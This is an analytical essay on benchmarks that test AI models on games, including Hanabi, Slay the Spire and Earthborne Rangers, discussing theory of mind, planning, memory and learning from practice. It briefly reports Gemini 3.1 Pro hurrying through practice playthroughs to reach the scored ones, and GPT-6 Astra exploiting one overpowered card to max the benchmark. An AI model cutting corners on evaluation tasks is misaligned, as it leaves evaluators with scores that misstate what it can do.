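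*LLM-Hanabi* (Liang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence for the theory-of-mind view. Whenever a model gave a hint, it wrote down its reason and predicted how its partner would interpret the hint. The partner then wrote down its actual interpretation, and a judge model scored how well these statements agreed. Across 14 models, the game score correlated at 0.76 with accuracy in inferring the reason for a partner's hint, a first-order skill, and at 0.58 with accuracy in predicting the partner's interpretation, a second-order skill.

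More capable models would probably do better at both the game and the explanations even if neither caused the other. There are also clear exceptions. For example, Llama 3.3 70B scored higher than Qwen3-30B on both theory-of-mind measures (82 against 73, and 70 against 54) but averaged only 7.2 out of 100 in the game, compared with 19.6 for Qwen3-30B. Liang and colleagues conclude that reading a partner's intentions matters more than predicting how the partner will read yours, but with only 14 models, the difference between the two correlations could be due to chance.

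In poker, *Readable Minds* (2026) reports that models gradually build detailed written descriptions of their opponents over long sessions, but only if they have memory that lasts between hands. This finding is consistent with models reasoning about other minds, but also with models just counting how often each opponent folds, since they would need the same memory and could describe the results in the same words.

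Cattle Trade shows how much an agent can do by counting. TrackerAgent infers what its opponents own, but it doesn't model what they believe. It guards against bluffs by never accepting a hidden offer. Even the bluffs of the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, may have a simple basis, since it made worthless offers to opponents who had no money left to beat them.

High scores in Hanabi can also come from private conventions, which mean nothing to a partner with different ones. Earlier programs had learned such conventions. Ramesh and colleagues note that these programs scored about 24 out of 25 with copies of themselves but did much worse with unfamiliar partners. Mixed teams are therefore a better test. Replacing one o4-mini with Grok-3-mini in a five-player team raised the score by about 1.7 points, so the models could at least cooperate with a different model. They may have shared ordinary Hanabi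 conventions from their training data.

In one Hanabi example, imitation training led Qwen3-4B to choose a better hint, but the model still misjudged what its partner would learn from it. Before training, the model reasoned that its partner already knew about a yellow 1 in the partner's own hand, although Hanabi players cannot see their own cards, and it gave a useless hint about the 3s instead. After training, it correctly hinted at the 1s but explained that the hint would identify exactly one card, when the hand contained two 1s.

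*Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) separated good play from accurate beliefs more carefully. It used a repeated game of hide-and-seek with two hiding places, in which the seeker wins by choosing the same place as the hider. The opponents were programs, so the researchers knew exactly what each one expected and how likely it was to choose each place. Some of the programs modelled the other player's learning.

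After training on good moves, the small model Qwen2.5-7B got better results against an opponent that modelled its learning. But on recorded games, a model with this kind of training forecast the opponent's moves less accurately than if it had always answered 50%. In this game, any forecast above 50% leads to the same choice, so a model can choose well with poor probabilities. Another version of the model, trained by reinforcement learning, won heavily against a program that repeated winning moves and switched after losing ones, but roughly broke even against an opponent that modelled its learning.

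Xie and colleagues found a similar gap in the much stronger GPT-5.4. When it reported the opponent's beliefs from the record of play, it did worse than always giving the same guess. When they gave it the correct beliefs, the share of its decisions that matched the best action rose from 66.7% to 96.3%. GPT-5.4 could use information about another player's beliefs but had trouble inferring those beliefs itself. This result covers only 54 decisions from six games.

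These findings favour the simpler explanation for most of the results so far, though they don't rule out some theory of mind in the strongest models. A convincing test needs situations in which habit and reasoning about beliefs lead to different moves. *Don't Make the LLM Read the Graph* (2026) creates such situations in Hanabi, using six set positions that each test one skill. In one, the player must consider what a partner thinks they know to realise that they shouldn't play a hinted card yet. In a matching position, the player must recognise that there is no such trap. A model that always plays hinted cards would fail the first position, and one that always waits would probably fail the second.

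## Planning over hundreds of decisions in deck-building games

Slay the Spire is hard because the player can't see the order of a shuffled deck or the events ahead, and because the effects of a choice may not appear until hundreds of decisions later. Since it has no other players, a deck-building game like this tests planning more than reasoning about other people.

### How a run works

In a run, or single playthrough, of Slay the Spire, the player starts with a small, weak deck and goes through three acts. Each act is a branching map of rooms with a boss at the end. The sequel, Slay the Spire 2, came out in March 2026 and has the same structure. *AlphaDefect* (Chen, Yu and Komiyama, 2026) puts a run with the Defect, one of the sequel's characters, at about 800 decisions, 85% of them in fights.

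In a fight, the player draws a new hand each turn and has limited energy for playing cards, most of which damage enemies or block their attacks. Enemies show what they will do next, so the player can prepare for an attack. The order of the draw pile is hidden, as are future encounters and rewards.

After most fights, the player can add one of several cards to the deck or take none. At a rest site, they can either recover hit points or upgrade a card. They also choose a route, which may include fights with elite enemies. These enemies are dangerous but give relics, which are items with permanent effects. Lost hit points carry over to the next fight, and death ends the run.

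A tester has to protect the hidden information. In the original game, a player who quits mid-fight and then continues restarts the fight with the same random outcomes, and so knows which cards are coming. This trick is known as "save and load", and researchers also use the name for any set-up in which a program can read the seed. The results below are for play without this advantage where the programs' developers state the conditions.

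### A card that pays off late

Suppose a player who has just won the first fight can add one of two invented cards to their deck, each usable once per fight. Heavy Blow deals 20 damage. Whetstone deals none, but adds 3 damage to every attack on later turns in that fight. If the player attacks twice a turn and plays Whetstone on the first turn, it adds 6 damage per turn after that. In a three-turn fight against a weak early enemy, Whetstone adds 12 damage, so Heavy Blow is better by 8. In a ten-turn boss fight, Whetstone adds 54, so it is better by 34.

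Suppose a player with Heavy Blow has a 95% chance of reaching the last boss and then a 30% chance of beating it, while a player with Whetstone has chances of 80% and 45%. The player with Whetstone would win 36% of runs and the player with Heavy Blow only 28.5%, although Whetstone makes dying before the last boss four times as likely.

This would be hard to learn from results. The difference in early deaths would stand out from luck (about two standard errors) after about 40 runs with each card, but the difference in wins would take about 300. A player who drew conclusions after 50 runs would see that Whetstone leads to more early deaths, but not yet that it wins more often.

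A deck-building game poses a problem of delayed credit, because the win or loss comes at the end and the learner has to work out which earlier decisions deserve credit or blame. The player makes dozens of card choices in a run, and luck affects every fight. Chen and colleagues compared 15 saved versions of one game-playing network, all with about the same win rate, on the same 1,000 seeds. On 783 of them, some versions won and others lost. The runs typically diverged in an early fight, where two moves looked almost equally good.

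Chen and colleagues try to solve this problem by handling fights and deck-building separately during training. In simplified terms, when the program does better than expected, the training method passes credit back to earlier decisions, and the credit shrinks by 5% at each step. If every decision counted as a step, a card chosen 200 decisions earlier would get about 0.004% of the credit. For choices outside fights, the method counts only other choices outside fights as steps. Those 200 decisions then contain about 30 steps, and the card gets about 21% of the credit. They didn't test this part of the method on its own, so it is unclear how much it helped.

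Another approach is to practise the parts of the game where runs fail. Chen and Xie (2026), in *Zero-Search Reinforcement Learning for Slay the Spire 2 with Failure-Driven Restarts*, had their program restart from saved positions and practise more in the situations that had ended more runs. They also explain that the situations that end the most runs aren't always the ones where practice helps most. Suppose a player survives the first of two stages with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.5. The first stage ends 40% of all runs and the second ends 30%, so the player wins the remaining 30%. Raising the second probability to 0.6 lifts the win rate to 36%, while raising the first to 0.7 lifts it to only 35%. In their experiments, the method raised one character's win rate by an average of 3.6 percentage points compared with spreading practice evenly. For another character, the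 effect was small, and it was positive in some training runs and negative in others.

### What SpireClimb found

In Epoch AI's SpireClimb, models play both games from screenshots by clicking. They can also consult the game's wiki, according to Chen and Xie. Epoch AI chose this set-up partly because a model that can play for hours with a mouse may be better prepared for other work on a computer.

Both games have difficulty levels called Ascensions, each of which adds another handicap. Ascension 0 is the base game. The original goes up to Ascension 20, and SpireClimb's hardest setting also requires the player to kill the Heart, an optional final boss. The sequel goes up to Ascension 10, at which the run ends with two boss fights in a row. Epoch AI reports these results:

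| Game and difficulty | Models' win rates | Top human players (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Original, Ascension 0 | GPT-6 Astra 98% | – |
| Original, Ascension 20 with the Heart | GPT-6.1 Sol 20%, GPT-6 Astra 17%, other models almost none | 85% |
| Sequel, Ascension 10 | GPT-6 Astra 35% | 95% |

The easiest setting now does little to distinguish the best models. At the hardest setting, the two OpenAI models are clearly ahead of the rest, but it would take more than 1,000 runs per model to show reliably that a model winning 20% of runs is better than one winning 17%.

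Chen and Xie's results give reason for caution about the 35% win rate. GPT-6 Astra lost all 11 games they had it play on the same version of the sequel at the same difficulty, though through a text interface and at its maximum reasoning setting. A player with a true win rate of 35% would lose 11 games in a row less than 1% of the time. Astra also lost all eight games they ran with the Defect in a set-up similar to SpireClimb's. At a 35% win rate, that would happen about 3% of the time, but these games cover only one character, and Chen and Xie saved no seeds or screenshots. They add that Epoch AI's published data don't link to logs of individual runs, so outsiders can't use them to find out why the results differ.

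The difference may come from the harness. A model that can look up an unfamiliar enemy on a wiki has more information than one given only the current state as text.

### Playing too safely

Another benchmark, SpireBench, tested 20 language models on the original game at Ascension 20. According to Chen and colleagues' summary of the result, frontier models matched the average human player but remained far behind experts.

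In October 2026, the Japanese games magazine Automaton published an article by Fujiwara (2026) about a research paper on the same difficulty. The models in the paper, which included GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.1, had particular trouble in the second half of the game. The article's headline, which ends roughly "so safety-first that they die", attributes this to excessive caution.

The structure of the game makes this plausible. A cautious player rests instead of upgrading cards, avoids elites and so gets fewer relics, and picks cards that help in the next fight. Each choice makes an early death less likely, but together they can leave the player with a deck that can't beat the last boss, as happens to the player who always takes Heavy Blow. Chen and colleagues describe the same conflict in the sequel, whose final bosses have so many hit points that the player needs damage that keeps growing during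 the fight.

However, the last fights are the hardest for everyone, so losing late is not by itself a sign of caution. AlphaDefect, the program that Chen and colleagues trained for the sequel, wins most of its runs at Ascension 10, but 47% to 68% of its losses, depending on the character, come in the last two fights. Even at Ascension 0, an earlier program by Chen and Xie suffered 59% of its losses against the boss of the third act, where it made 7% of its decisions.

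To separate weak decks from weak play, Chen and colleagues took 241 runs that AlphaDefect had lost in the last two fights, went back to the moment before those fights and dealt new random outcomes. AlphaDefect then won both fights from 41% of the positions. A separate program that knew the outcomes in advance, including the order of the cards, won from 79%, so most of the decks could win with perfect knowledge. The gap between 41% and 79% reflects both that knowledge and better play, and the experiment doesn't show how much of it a player without the knowledge could gain.

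The researchers also tried five ways of improving AlphaDefect's deck-building, and none raised its win rate. Pushing it towards particular types of deck lowered the rate by 6 to 12 points.

The same replay would be a good test of the claim about caution. A strong program could take over a language model's runs just before the last boss. If the program still lost, the model's earlier choices would be the cause of its losses. If the program usually won, the cause would be how the model played the final fight.

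### Limiting what the model sees at each decision

Over hundreds of decisions, a full record of play grows long and expensive, and the model may miss what matters in it. Cheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticSTS*, built a harness for the sequel that never shows the model a transcript of its earlier decisions. For each decision, it writes a new prompt from five layers:

- fixed instructions about the model's role
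- a description of the type of decision, such as a fight or a shop, and the format for a legal answer
- rules for the relevant cards, relics and enemies
- summaries of earlier runs
- short strategy guides, each of which appears only when its trigger condition holds

The harness also carries a short summary of the current run's strategy from one decision to the next. Each layer has a maximum size, so the prompt doesn't keep growing during a long run. Testers can also switch off one layer without changing the others, which is difficult when all the information about the game is in one long transcript.

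Cheng and colleagues considered searching old logs for positions similar to the current one, but rejected the idea. Two positions that look alike can require different play because of the relics the player holds or the order of the cards.

Cheng and colleagues ran ten games in each of five conditions at Ascension 0. The model won 3 of 10 games without the stored summaries and guides, and 6 of 10 with the strategy guides. This is weak evidence that the guides help. If they made no difference and the nine wins fell at random between the two conditions, a gap of at least three wins in either direction would appear about 37% of the time, which is the paper's reported p-value. The 95% confidence intervals for the win rates also overlap widely, at 11% to 60% without the guides and 31% to 83% with them.

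Three versions of the harness with strategy guides each won 6 of 10 games. One also had the summaries of earlier runs, one used guides written by people, and one used guides that the system had written from templates. This looks like a more consistent effect, but even pooled, 18 wins in 30 against 3 in 10 gives a p-value of about 0.15. Ten games per condition could also easily hide a difference of 20 percentage points, so the equal scores don't show that the summaries are useless or that automatic guides are as good as human ones.

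The model's long-range planning doesn't fully explain the wins either. In a typical run, the harness sent 67 strategic decisions to the model, while fixed rules or a fast tier for simple choices handled about 500 others, including many choices of target and map room. The most relevant comparison would have the same model play the same game with a full transcript instead of the five layers, but Cheng and colleagues leave that for later work.

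For now, they mostly offer material for further study, in the form of records of 298 runs with the prompts and the exact contents of the memory layers. Some of these runs went as high as Ascension 8 with a memory that the system updated after each run, though the Earthborne Rangers benchmark tests that kind of learning more directly.

### How far specialised programs get

Programs for Slay the Spire learn by playing the game repeatedly. They can't play against copies of themselves, as chess and Go programs did to become strong, because the game has only one player.

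The strongest program for the original Slay the Spire is Amber Eye. Its developer, 8e9f, reports in *Amber Eye* that it won 90 of 100 games at Ascension 20 with the Heart, including 19 in a row. It started with almost no knowledge of the rules and trained for about a month on a desktop computer, playing about 13.8 million games. In the 100 test games, it examined up to 262,000 positions before each move, without knowing the random seed, and took 30 to 60 minutes per game.

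AlphaDefect has a separate network for each of the sequel's six characters. Each network trained on 1.3 to 6.7 billion decisions, roughly equivalent to 1.6 to 8 million complete runs. Chen and colleagues tested the networks at Ascension 10 on seeds not used in training, first with the network choosing every move immediately, then with a search through possible futures in the hardest fights. The last column shows how often human players won the runs they uploaded to a statistics site, on the same version and difficulty.

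| Character | Game version | Network alone | With search | Uploaded human runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect | 0.111.0 | 76.7% | 80.3% | 14.8% |
| Regent | 0.111.0 | 74.1% | 77.2% | 17.1% |
| Silent | 0.111.0 | 71.3% | 74.0% | 19.9% |
| Ironclad | 0.113.1 | 67.9% | 73.1% | 10.9% |
| Necrobinder | 0.113.1 | 63.1% | 67.6% | 11.5% |
| Fool | 0.113.1 | 62.2% | 68.0% | 13.4% |

These results carried over to the ordinary game. In 866 runs on a public livestream, AlphaDefect won 645, when its test results predicted 642.5.

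The closest comparison with language models is in the original game, where Amber Eye had a win rate of 90% and GPT-6.1 Sol had 20% at the same difficulty. Amber Eye played only the Ironclad, though, and character matters. In the sequel, the win rates of Chen and Xie's programs ranged from 1.6% with the Necrobinder to 15.6% with the Ironclad. Amber Eye also received game states and sent moves through a mod, so it didn't have to read a screen. Neither difference seems likely to explain most of the 70-point gap.

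In the sequel, AlphaDefect's win rates of 68% to 80% and GPT-6 Astra's 35% were measured at the same difficulty level but on different versions of the game. Epoch AI tested GPT-6 Astra on version 0.107.1, and the game's developers have changed it several times since. The changes between later versions may matter little, since the Defect network won 76.9% of runs on version 0.113.1 without any training on it, but Chen and colleagues report no such check on 0.107.1. On that version, Chen and Xie's networks won 8% of 12,800 games, averaged over five characters. A rival program called Spire Mentor won 14% according to its developer and 8.8% when Chen and Xie ran it. If the 35% is right, a general-purpose language model won more often than both specialised programs on the same version.

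Amber Eye and AlphaDefect can't be ranked by win rate either, because the original's hardest setting is harder than the sequel's. Comparing them with people is more useful. Amber Eye's win rate is about level with Epoch AI's 85% estimate for top players of the original. AlphaDefect's is still below the 95% estimate for the sequel, although it plays far better than most people.

### Planning, habit and calculation

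AlphaDefect's results also suggest that a high win rate doesn't necessarily show planning. Without search, the network picks the move it scores highest in the current state, and it wins 62% to 77% of runs. Searching ahead adds only 2.7 to 5.8 percentage points. The network learned in training how millions of similar choices turned out, so it can play a long game well without working out the consequences of each move.

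Language models without that training have to rely more on reasoning, including arithmetic. Modifiers can change the damage of every card in a hand, and a player who gets the sum wrong may die in a fight the hand could have won. Chen and colleagues measured how much it helps when software does these sums. AlphaDefect normally receives each card's damage after all modifiers and the hit points it would lose by ending the turn. When the researchers removed these figures late in training on the Ironclad, the network at first lost almost every run. After further training it won 49.0%, compared with 57.3% for a network that kept them.

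The difference of 8.3 points suggests that calculation matters but is a small part of the skill, at least for a network that can learn to play without being given the figures. The two networks reached the third act about equally often (82% and 85% of runs), so most of the extra losses without the figures came near the end.

Whether a language model should have a calculator depends on what the tester wants to measure. A test of how well an assistant carries out a long task should allow tools, because people would let the assistant use them, and writing a correct damage calculator is itself an achievement. In a test of planning, a calculator that adds up damage seems harmless, since the model still has to choose its cards and route. But a program that searches through thousands of possible draws takes over the planning within a fight, and the score then reflects the model's ability to write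 a search program, as with the maze solvers that GPT-6 Astra wrote for ARC Prize.

Balatro is a single-player deck-building game in which players make poker hands to reach rising score targets. If a model can run code while playing, it is hard to separate the model's planning from the code's calculations. The scoring is arithmetic, so a short Python program can find the highest-scoring hand available. But the player must also decide which cards to buy for later rounds, and finding the best current hand doesn't settle that choice. A fair report would include results with and without code, and list the decisions the code made.

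### What the sequel says about prior knowledge

The original Slay the Spire came out almost a decade ago, so models have had many guides and discussions to learn from. Epoch AI used the sequel to check whether this explained the scores. GPT-6 Astra won 35% of its games at the sequel's hardest setting and 17% at the original's, but the sequel's hardest setting is easier. Astra still did better in the sequel relative to top human players, winning about 37% as often as they did, compared with 20% in the original. Epoch AI concludes that scores on the original don't come solely from prior knowledge.

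The history of the original game supports this. Guides were online for years while leading models could barely win a run, so the guides alone were evidently not enough. Models then improved within six months to win more than 90% of runs, and the amount of advice about an old game can't have changed much in that time. Better reasoning and better use of the screen are more likely causes, unless developers had begun to train on the game.

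But the sequel is a weaker test than its release date suggests. It keeps the original's basic rules and three of its characters, the Ironclad, the Silent and the Defect, so much of the old advice still applies. By October, players had also been writing about the sequel for seven months, and SpireClimb's models could read the sequel's wiki as they played. A model that did well with the wiki can use written knowledge of a game, which is a useful skill, but we can't tell from this how well it would play without any.

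In AgenticSTS, Cheng and colleagues found the largest difference when they added strategy guides, which are much like what a player would find online. This result is in some tension with their argument that recalling text from the web is much less useful in this game than calculating from the current state. They ran only ten games per condition, so the result is at most a hint that models still benefit from being told what good players know.

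The Fool, the sequel's sixth character, would make a cleaner test. It first appeared in version 0.113.0, after Epoch AI had published its results, so no earlier guide could describe its cards. When Chen and colleagues had AlphaDefect's network for the Fool play the Necrobinder instead, it won none of 192 runs, so what it had learned about one character's cards was of little use with another's. A language model that finished training before the Fool appeared, and played it without the wiki, would have to rely on the card text and its general knowledge of the game. If it won about as often as with the Ironclad, familiarity with particular cards would be a poor explanation for its success.

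## Learning from repeated play: the Earthborne Rangers benchmark

People get better at a game like Slay the Spire by losing at it many times. Epoch AI's EBR-bench tests whether a model can also learn from repeated play. A win rate over separate runs doesn't measure this, because each run usually starts with no memory of the others. In EBR-bench, a model plays the same part of the board game Earthborne Rangers ten times, taking notes as it goes, and the benchmark scores only the last two playthroughs. In July 2026, practice made almost no difference to the leading models' scores, but within a few months it made a difference.

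### Why this game

Epoch AI wanted a game that models would play badly at first but that nothing obvious would stop them from learning. Earthborne Rangers is a campaign game, in which one story continues over many sessions. The player explores a wilderness, deals with creatures and obstacles, and pursues objectives. Relatively few people play it, so models are unlikely to have memorised how to play it well. It is played almost entirely through cards and requires little spatial reasoning, so a model that reads images badly isn't at much of a disadvantage. The player also has to build a deck and then use it well turn by turn.

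An experienced human player needs two to four hours for the part of the game that EBR-bench covers, and mastering the whole game can take dozens of playthroughs.

The benchmark's launch report, Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), treats learning the game as a proxy for learning on the job. A model that could learn this way would be useful even for work it did badly at first. It would also be harder to check for safety, because it could gain dangerous abilities after its developer had tested and released it.

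### How a run works

A playthrough covers the first five in-game days of a 20- to 25-day campaign. In that time, a player can achieve up to 21 objectives, which include completing missions, unlocking rewards and triggering notable story events. The model has to discover the objectives itself, so it needs its early playthroughs to learn what they are as well as how to achieve them.

The prompt contains the scoring method, instructions for the tools and a compressed rulebook. The model can look up cards, see the map and read the full rulebook and glossary. A text-based tool finds routes for models that struggle with the map. The model can also write notes in a folder and revise them at any time.

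The first eight playthroughs are for practice, and the model is told this. Its score is the better of the last two. Epoch AI repeats the whole run five times for each model, or ten times for older ones.

In the July version, runs had 10 or 30 playthroughs, the score was the average of the last fifth of them, and each model had only one to three runs. Taking the better of two playthroughs instead of their average raises scores even if play stays the same. If a model's results are normally distributed across playthroughs with a standard deviation of two objectives, the change adds about 1.1 objectives. Scores from the July version therefore can't be compared directly with later ones.

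### Fatigue, or losing cards and time together

In Earthborne Rangers, damage takes the form of fatigue, which moves cards from the top of the player's deck to a separate stack rather than lowering a health total as in many games. The in-game day ends when the deck runs out. The number of cards left therefore determines how much more damage the player can take, how much of the day remains and how many cards the player can still draw.

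Epoch AI gives these figures for fatigue and for the number of rounds a player gets in a day:

| Player | Fatigue per round | Rounds per day |
|---|---|---|
| Expert human | About 0.6 | About 15 |
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.1 | About 7.7 |
| Random play | 3.5 | About 5.3 |

The last column matches a calculation from the size of the deck, which has 24 cards. If players use one card per round in addition to those lost to fatigue, an expert uses 1.6 cards per round, so the deck lasts 24 ÷ 1.6 = 15 rounds. The same calculation gives 7.7 rounds for the two models and 5.3 for random play.

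The calculation also shows that each reduction in fatigue adds more rounds to the day than the one before. Lowering it from 3.5 to 2.1 adds about 2.4 rounds, while lowering it from 2.1 to 0.6 adds more than seven. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 were about halfway from random play to expert play in fatigue, but only a quarter of the way in the time they had to pursue objectives.

Creatures and obstacles cause much of the fatigue, and a player can often neutralise them before going after an objective. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much of the day is left. Suppose an obstacle adds one fatigue per round until the player spends a round removing it, and the player otherwise uses 1.6 cards per round. With 16 cards left, a player who removes the obstacle gets ten rounds, nine of them free for objectives, while a player who ignores it gets only about six. With four cards left, the two choices are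 about equally good.

An expert gives up little in this kind of trade and keeps enough cards for the objectives. Epoch AI found that models often rushed at objectives instead, took fatigue they could have avoided and left useful cards unplayed. Epoch AI considers this the main limit on the models' scores.

### Flat scores in July

Epoch AI ran GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro through 30 playthroughs each. Their scores stayed roughly flat and far below the 20 objectives an experienced human player completed, and their in-game fatigue didn't fall with practice.

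Epoch AI guessed that new human players would achieve 0 to 8 objectives on their first attempt, mostly towards the lower end, and expected the models to beat many of them. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 scored higher than GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, which were released about a year earlier. The newer models started at a higher level and stayed there, so their advantage came from what they could do before any practice. The trend of newer models scoring higher was itself uncertain, because the older GPT-5.2 may have been about as good as GPT-5.5.

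The models failed to improve partly because they tried few decks. Before each playthrough, the player chooses among four backgrounds, four specialties and two roles, which makes 32 broad types of deck. The best possible score with the strongest deck may be twice that with the weakest, yet the models used their most-used type in half to all of their practice playthroughs. Newer models did not try more decks, and GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.1 tried four to five times as many as the newer Opus 4.8.

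Sticking with one deck is sometimes reasonable. Eight practice playthroughs are too few to try even a third of the 32 types, and one result is weak evidence of how good a deck is when luck affects the score. A sensible player might read the cards, try several promising decks and then practise with the best. But a run of 30 playthroughs included 24 for practice, which was enough for the models both to try several decks and to practise with one. Gemini 3.1 Pro ended the last four practice playthroughs as fast as it could to reach the scored ones.

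With so few runs per model, the July tests could have missed a small improvement. Epoch AI also warned that a better set-up might reveal learning that its own did not. It had tried letting models run code and had replaced its simple harness with the coding programs Claude Code and Codex, without any significant gain. It concluded that models were still limited by what they had seen in training, though it added that developers could probably improve their play by training them on similar games.

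### Playing with an expert's advice

A model might fail to improve because it draws the wrong lessons from its games or because it can't act on the right ones. To find out which, Epoch AI gave models a strategy guide containing all the advice that one experienced player could think of. The guide added 2 to 3.5 objectives, depending on the model, compared with an ordinary run of ten playthroughs. Epoch AI called the gain modest for something close to an answer key, since the models still scored far below the expert.

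It later wrote a better guide, which recommends a specific deck and lists the steps to follow in the game. This guide raised scores more than the first one did, so part of the problem in July was the form of the advice. A model following a list of steps has less to work out each round than one told to keep fatigue low.

The better guide makes it harder to blame the flat scores on an inability to play the game. If models could score well by following written steps, they could also have done so by writing such steps themselves. But following an expert's plan doesn't show that a model could have discovered it. In July, Epoch AI asked whether models would go through a period when they could use other people's notes but not write equally useful ones. The results with the second guide fit that description.

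### What a model remembers between playthroughs

Unlike a person, who remembers earlier games without trying to, a model in EBR-bench has only the text in its context and its notes. Its record of play outgrows the context several times in a single playthrough, and each time compaction replaces the record with a summary. By the tenth playthrough, information about the first is available only if it was kept through many summaries or written in the notes.

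The harness triggers compaction when the record reaches a set length. Epoch AI first used 250,000 tokens, then raised the limit in late July to about 90% of what each model could take in. In August it compared the two settings on five models:

| Model | Change in score at 250,000 tokens compared with the higher limit (percentage points) | Approximate change in objectives |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +13.3 | +2.8 |
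| Claude Opus 5 | +4.3 | +0.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +3.4 | +0.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +0.4 | +0.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | −11.9 | −2.5 |

More room for the record clearly helped only Fable 5. GPT-5.5 did much better with less room. One guess is that frequent summaries kept old and irrelevant details from distracting it. The changes for the two Opus models and GPT-5.6 Sol are less than one objective and could be due to luck.

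This setting mattered about as much for GPT-5.5 as the first strategy guide did for the models that used it. Fable 5's lead over GPT-5.5 was about 25 percentage points larger at the higher limit than at the lower one.

For a while, Epoch AI ran every model at both settings and reported the better result. This avoided penalising a model for an unsuitable setting, but it also gave each model two chances at a lucky score. Since September, Epoch AI has run new models only at 250,000 tokens, except for the Fable models, which still run at the higher limit. For older models, it still reports the better of the two results.

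The auditor Generality Labs reviewed the July version under contract to Epoch AI. It judged the game itself "extremely well constructed" and found one bug in the game engine, which Epoch AI fixed in late August. It was more critical of EBR-bench as a test of learning, because summaries and notes were the only plausible ways for a model to learn. Weak notes or badly timed compaction could therefore hide a learning ability that the model would show in a better set-up.

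The auditors found that models left contradictions in their notes and recorded irrelevant anecdotes instead of long-term strategy. The auditors suggested making models reorganise their notes regularly, warning them before compaction, and scheduling compaction between stages of play. Epoch AI declined all three suggestions because it held that a model doing long tasks should be able to keep its notes in order and cope with compaction without help.

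This is a reasonable choice if the aim is to learn how models perform in ordinary use, but it limits what a low score can show. A model that scores the same after ten playthroughs as after two may be unable to learn the game, or it may have learned something in the third playthrough and lost it in a summary before the ninth. Epoch AI accepts that EBR-bench probably doesn't measure the most that models can learn.

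The auditors also asked for many more playthroughs. Epoch AI had already started running some models for 18 playthroughs, but stopped in September because the longer runs cost much more and the extra practice had little effect. Those models had hardly improved in ten playthroughs. A model that does improve in ten might well gain more from another eight, so longer runs would be more informative now than they were then.

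### The learning score

Comparing a model's first playthroughs with its last is a poor way to measure learning. If early playthroughs don't count, a model may use them to experiment, and its score will then rise at the end simply because it has switched to playing for points. The auditors suggested running models without notes or without compaction to see what each contributed. Epoch AI considered this impractical because a single playthrough already requires several compactions, and used a different comparison.

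A model's learning score is its score in a long run minus its score in a separate run of only two playthroughs. In the short run, the model is told that both playthroughs count and that it must do its best immediately. Each score is the better of two playthroughs, so luck should raise both by similar amounts. If a model averages 8 objectives in short runs and 13 in long ones, its learning score is 5.

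The learning score leaves out some learning, because the second playthrough of a short run can already benefit from the first. It also depends on how much room a model has to improve, so a perfect player would score zero. A model that goes from 18 objectives to 20 has a learning score of 2, although it plays far better than the model that goes from 8 to 13.

However, contamination is less likely to inflate the learning score than the ordinary score. A model that had read a detailed guide to Earthborne Rangers in training would do well in the short run too, so this knowledge would tend to lower its learning score or leave it unchanged, while raising its ordinary score. Training a model on many other games, with practice in taking notes, could raise its learning score, but it would do so by improving the skill that EBR-bench is meant to measure.

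### The human study

The expert in the July report was a single player looking back on a recent playthrough. From 15 July to 15 August, Epoch AI collected better evidence by paying 15 people to play the same version. The players came from the researchers' personal and professional networks and varied in their experience with the game and with gaming in general. Epoch AI excluded two who dropped out early from the results.

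Participants used a text-based website that ran on the same game engine as the models' version, with a few conveniences such as colour-coded keywords. Like the models, they had ten playthroughs and were scored on the last two. Because ten playthroughs can take 40 hours, they could stop early if they announced beforehand that their next two playthroughs would count. This rule kept them from choosing their best two results afterwards.

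Epoch AI paid human players $30 an hour for up to 60 hours, with a 25% bonus for reaching 10 objectives and a 50% bonus for reaching 15. It labelled the lower target "better than AI" and the higher one "expert performance". The best human player so far has reached all 21 objectives.

The models' learning score has no exact human equivalent. A model can start a short run and a long run with the same knowledge, but a person who has played twice can't forget the game and begin again. Epoch AI therefore subtracted each person's score on their first two playthroughs from their score on the last two. (It could have had one group of people play twice and another play ten times, but with so few participants, differences between the groups might have hidden the effect of practice.)

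The human figure may be too high because participants knew that their early playthroughs wouldn't count. The same problem makes this comparison a poor one for models. Epoch AI read the records of the participants' games and found nobody treating the early ones as throwaways. It also argues that first attempts at such a difficult game would have gone badly anyway. Both points make a large error less likely, but some participants may still have spent early playthroughs exploring rather than trying to score well.

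Another small flaw in the comparison was that the human participants' instructions were clearer than the models' prompt about the need to discover the 21 objectives. Epoch AI has since changed the prompt to match, but models tested before 21 August may have lost a few points because they understood the task less well than the people did.

### The card that GPT-6 Astra found

In September, GPT-6 Astra scored far higher than any earlier model. Epoch AI reported in October that it achieved all 21 objectives in more than half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card. The card let it avoid much of the game's usual difficulty, including the need to manage fatigue and travel efficiently. Earlier models had played the card without discovering how much it could do. The best player in the human study had also used it.

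On 22 September Epoch AI banned the card, removing it from the game and all the reference materials. It then published scores under the new rule for GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5. Other older models kept the scores they had earned with the card available. Epoch AI justified keeping those scores with tests in which the ban made no significant difference to several strong models other than Astra. Five or ten runs per model would be enough to detect a large effect but could easily miss a difference of one objective.

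Epoch AI accepts that using the card was legitimate, but banned it because it wants to measure how well a model learns the whole game, rather than whether it finds "one weird trick". With the card available, a model that had learned to handle fatigue, routes and obstacles well could score lower than one that had only noticed the card. If several models found the card, they would all score close to 21, and EBR-bench scores would no longer distinguish them.

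The risk of memorisation is another reason for the ban, though Epoch AI doesn't mention it. Explaining expert play at Earthborne Rangers takes a long guide, but a trick with one card might fit in a sentence. If that sentence appeared online and entered the training data, a later model could get a perfect score without learning anything from its playthroughs, and choosing an obscure game would have less benefit.

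The case against the ban is that finding the card may have been the kind of learning the test was meant to detect. Epoch AI told models to score as highly as possible and to work out for themselves how to do so. In July it criticised them for exploring too few strategies. Astra then found a better strategy than any earlier model had, and Epoch AI banned it. An employee who found a legitimate shortcut through a tedious job would normally get credit for learning the job well.

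Whether Astra deserves that kind of credit depends on how it found the trick. It may have discovered the card's power after several playthroughs, which would be learning from experience, or worked it out from the card's text before its first turn, which would be good analysis but not learning. A perfect score at the end of a ten-playthrough run is consistent with both. The learning score could distinguish them, because a model that found the trick immediately would also get perfect scores in a run of only two playthroughs.

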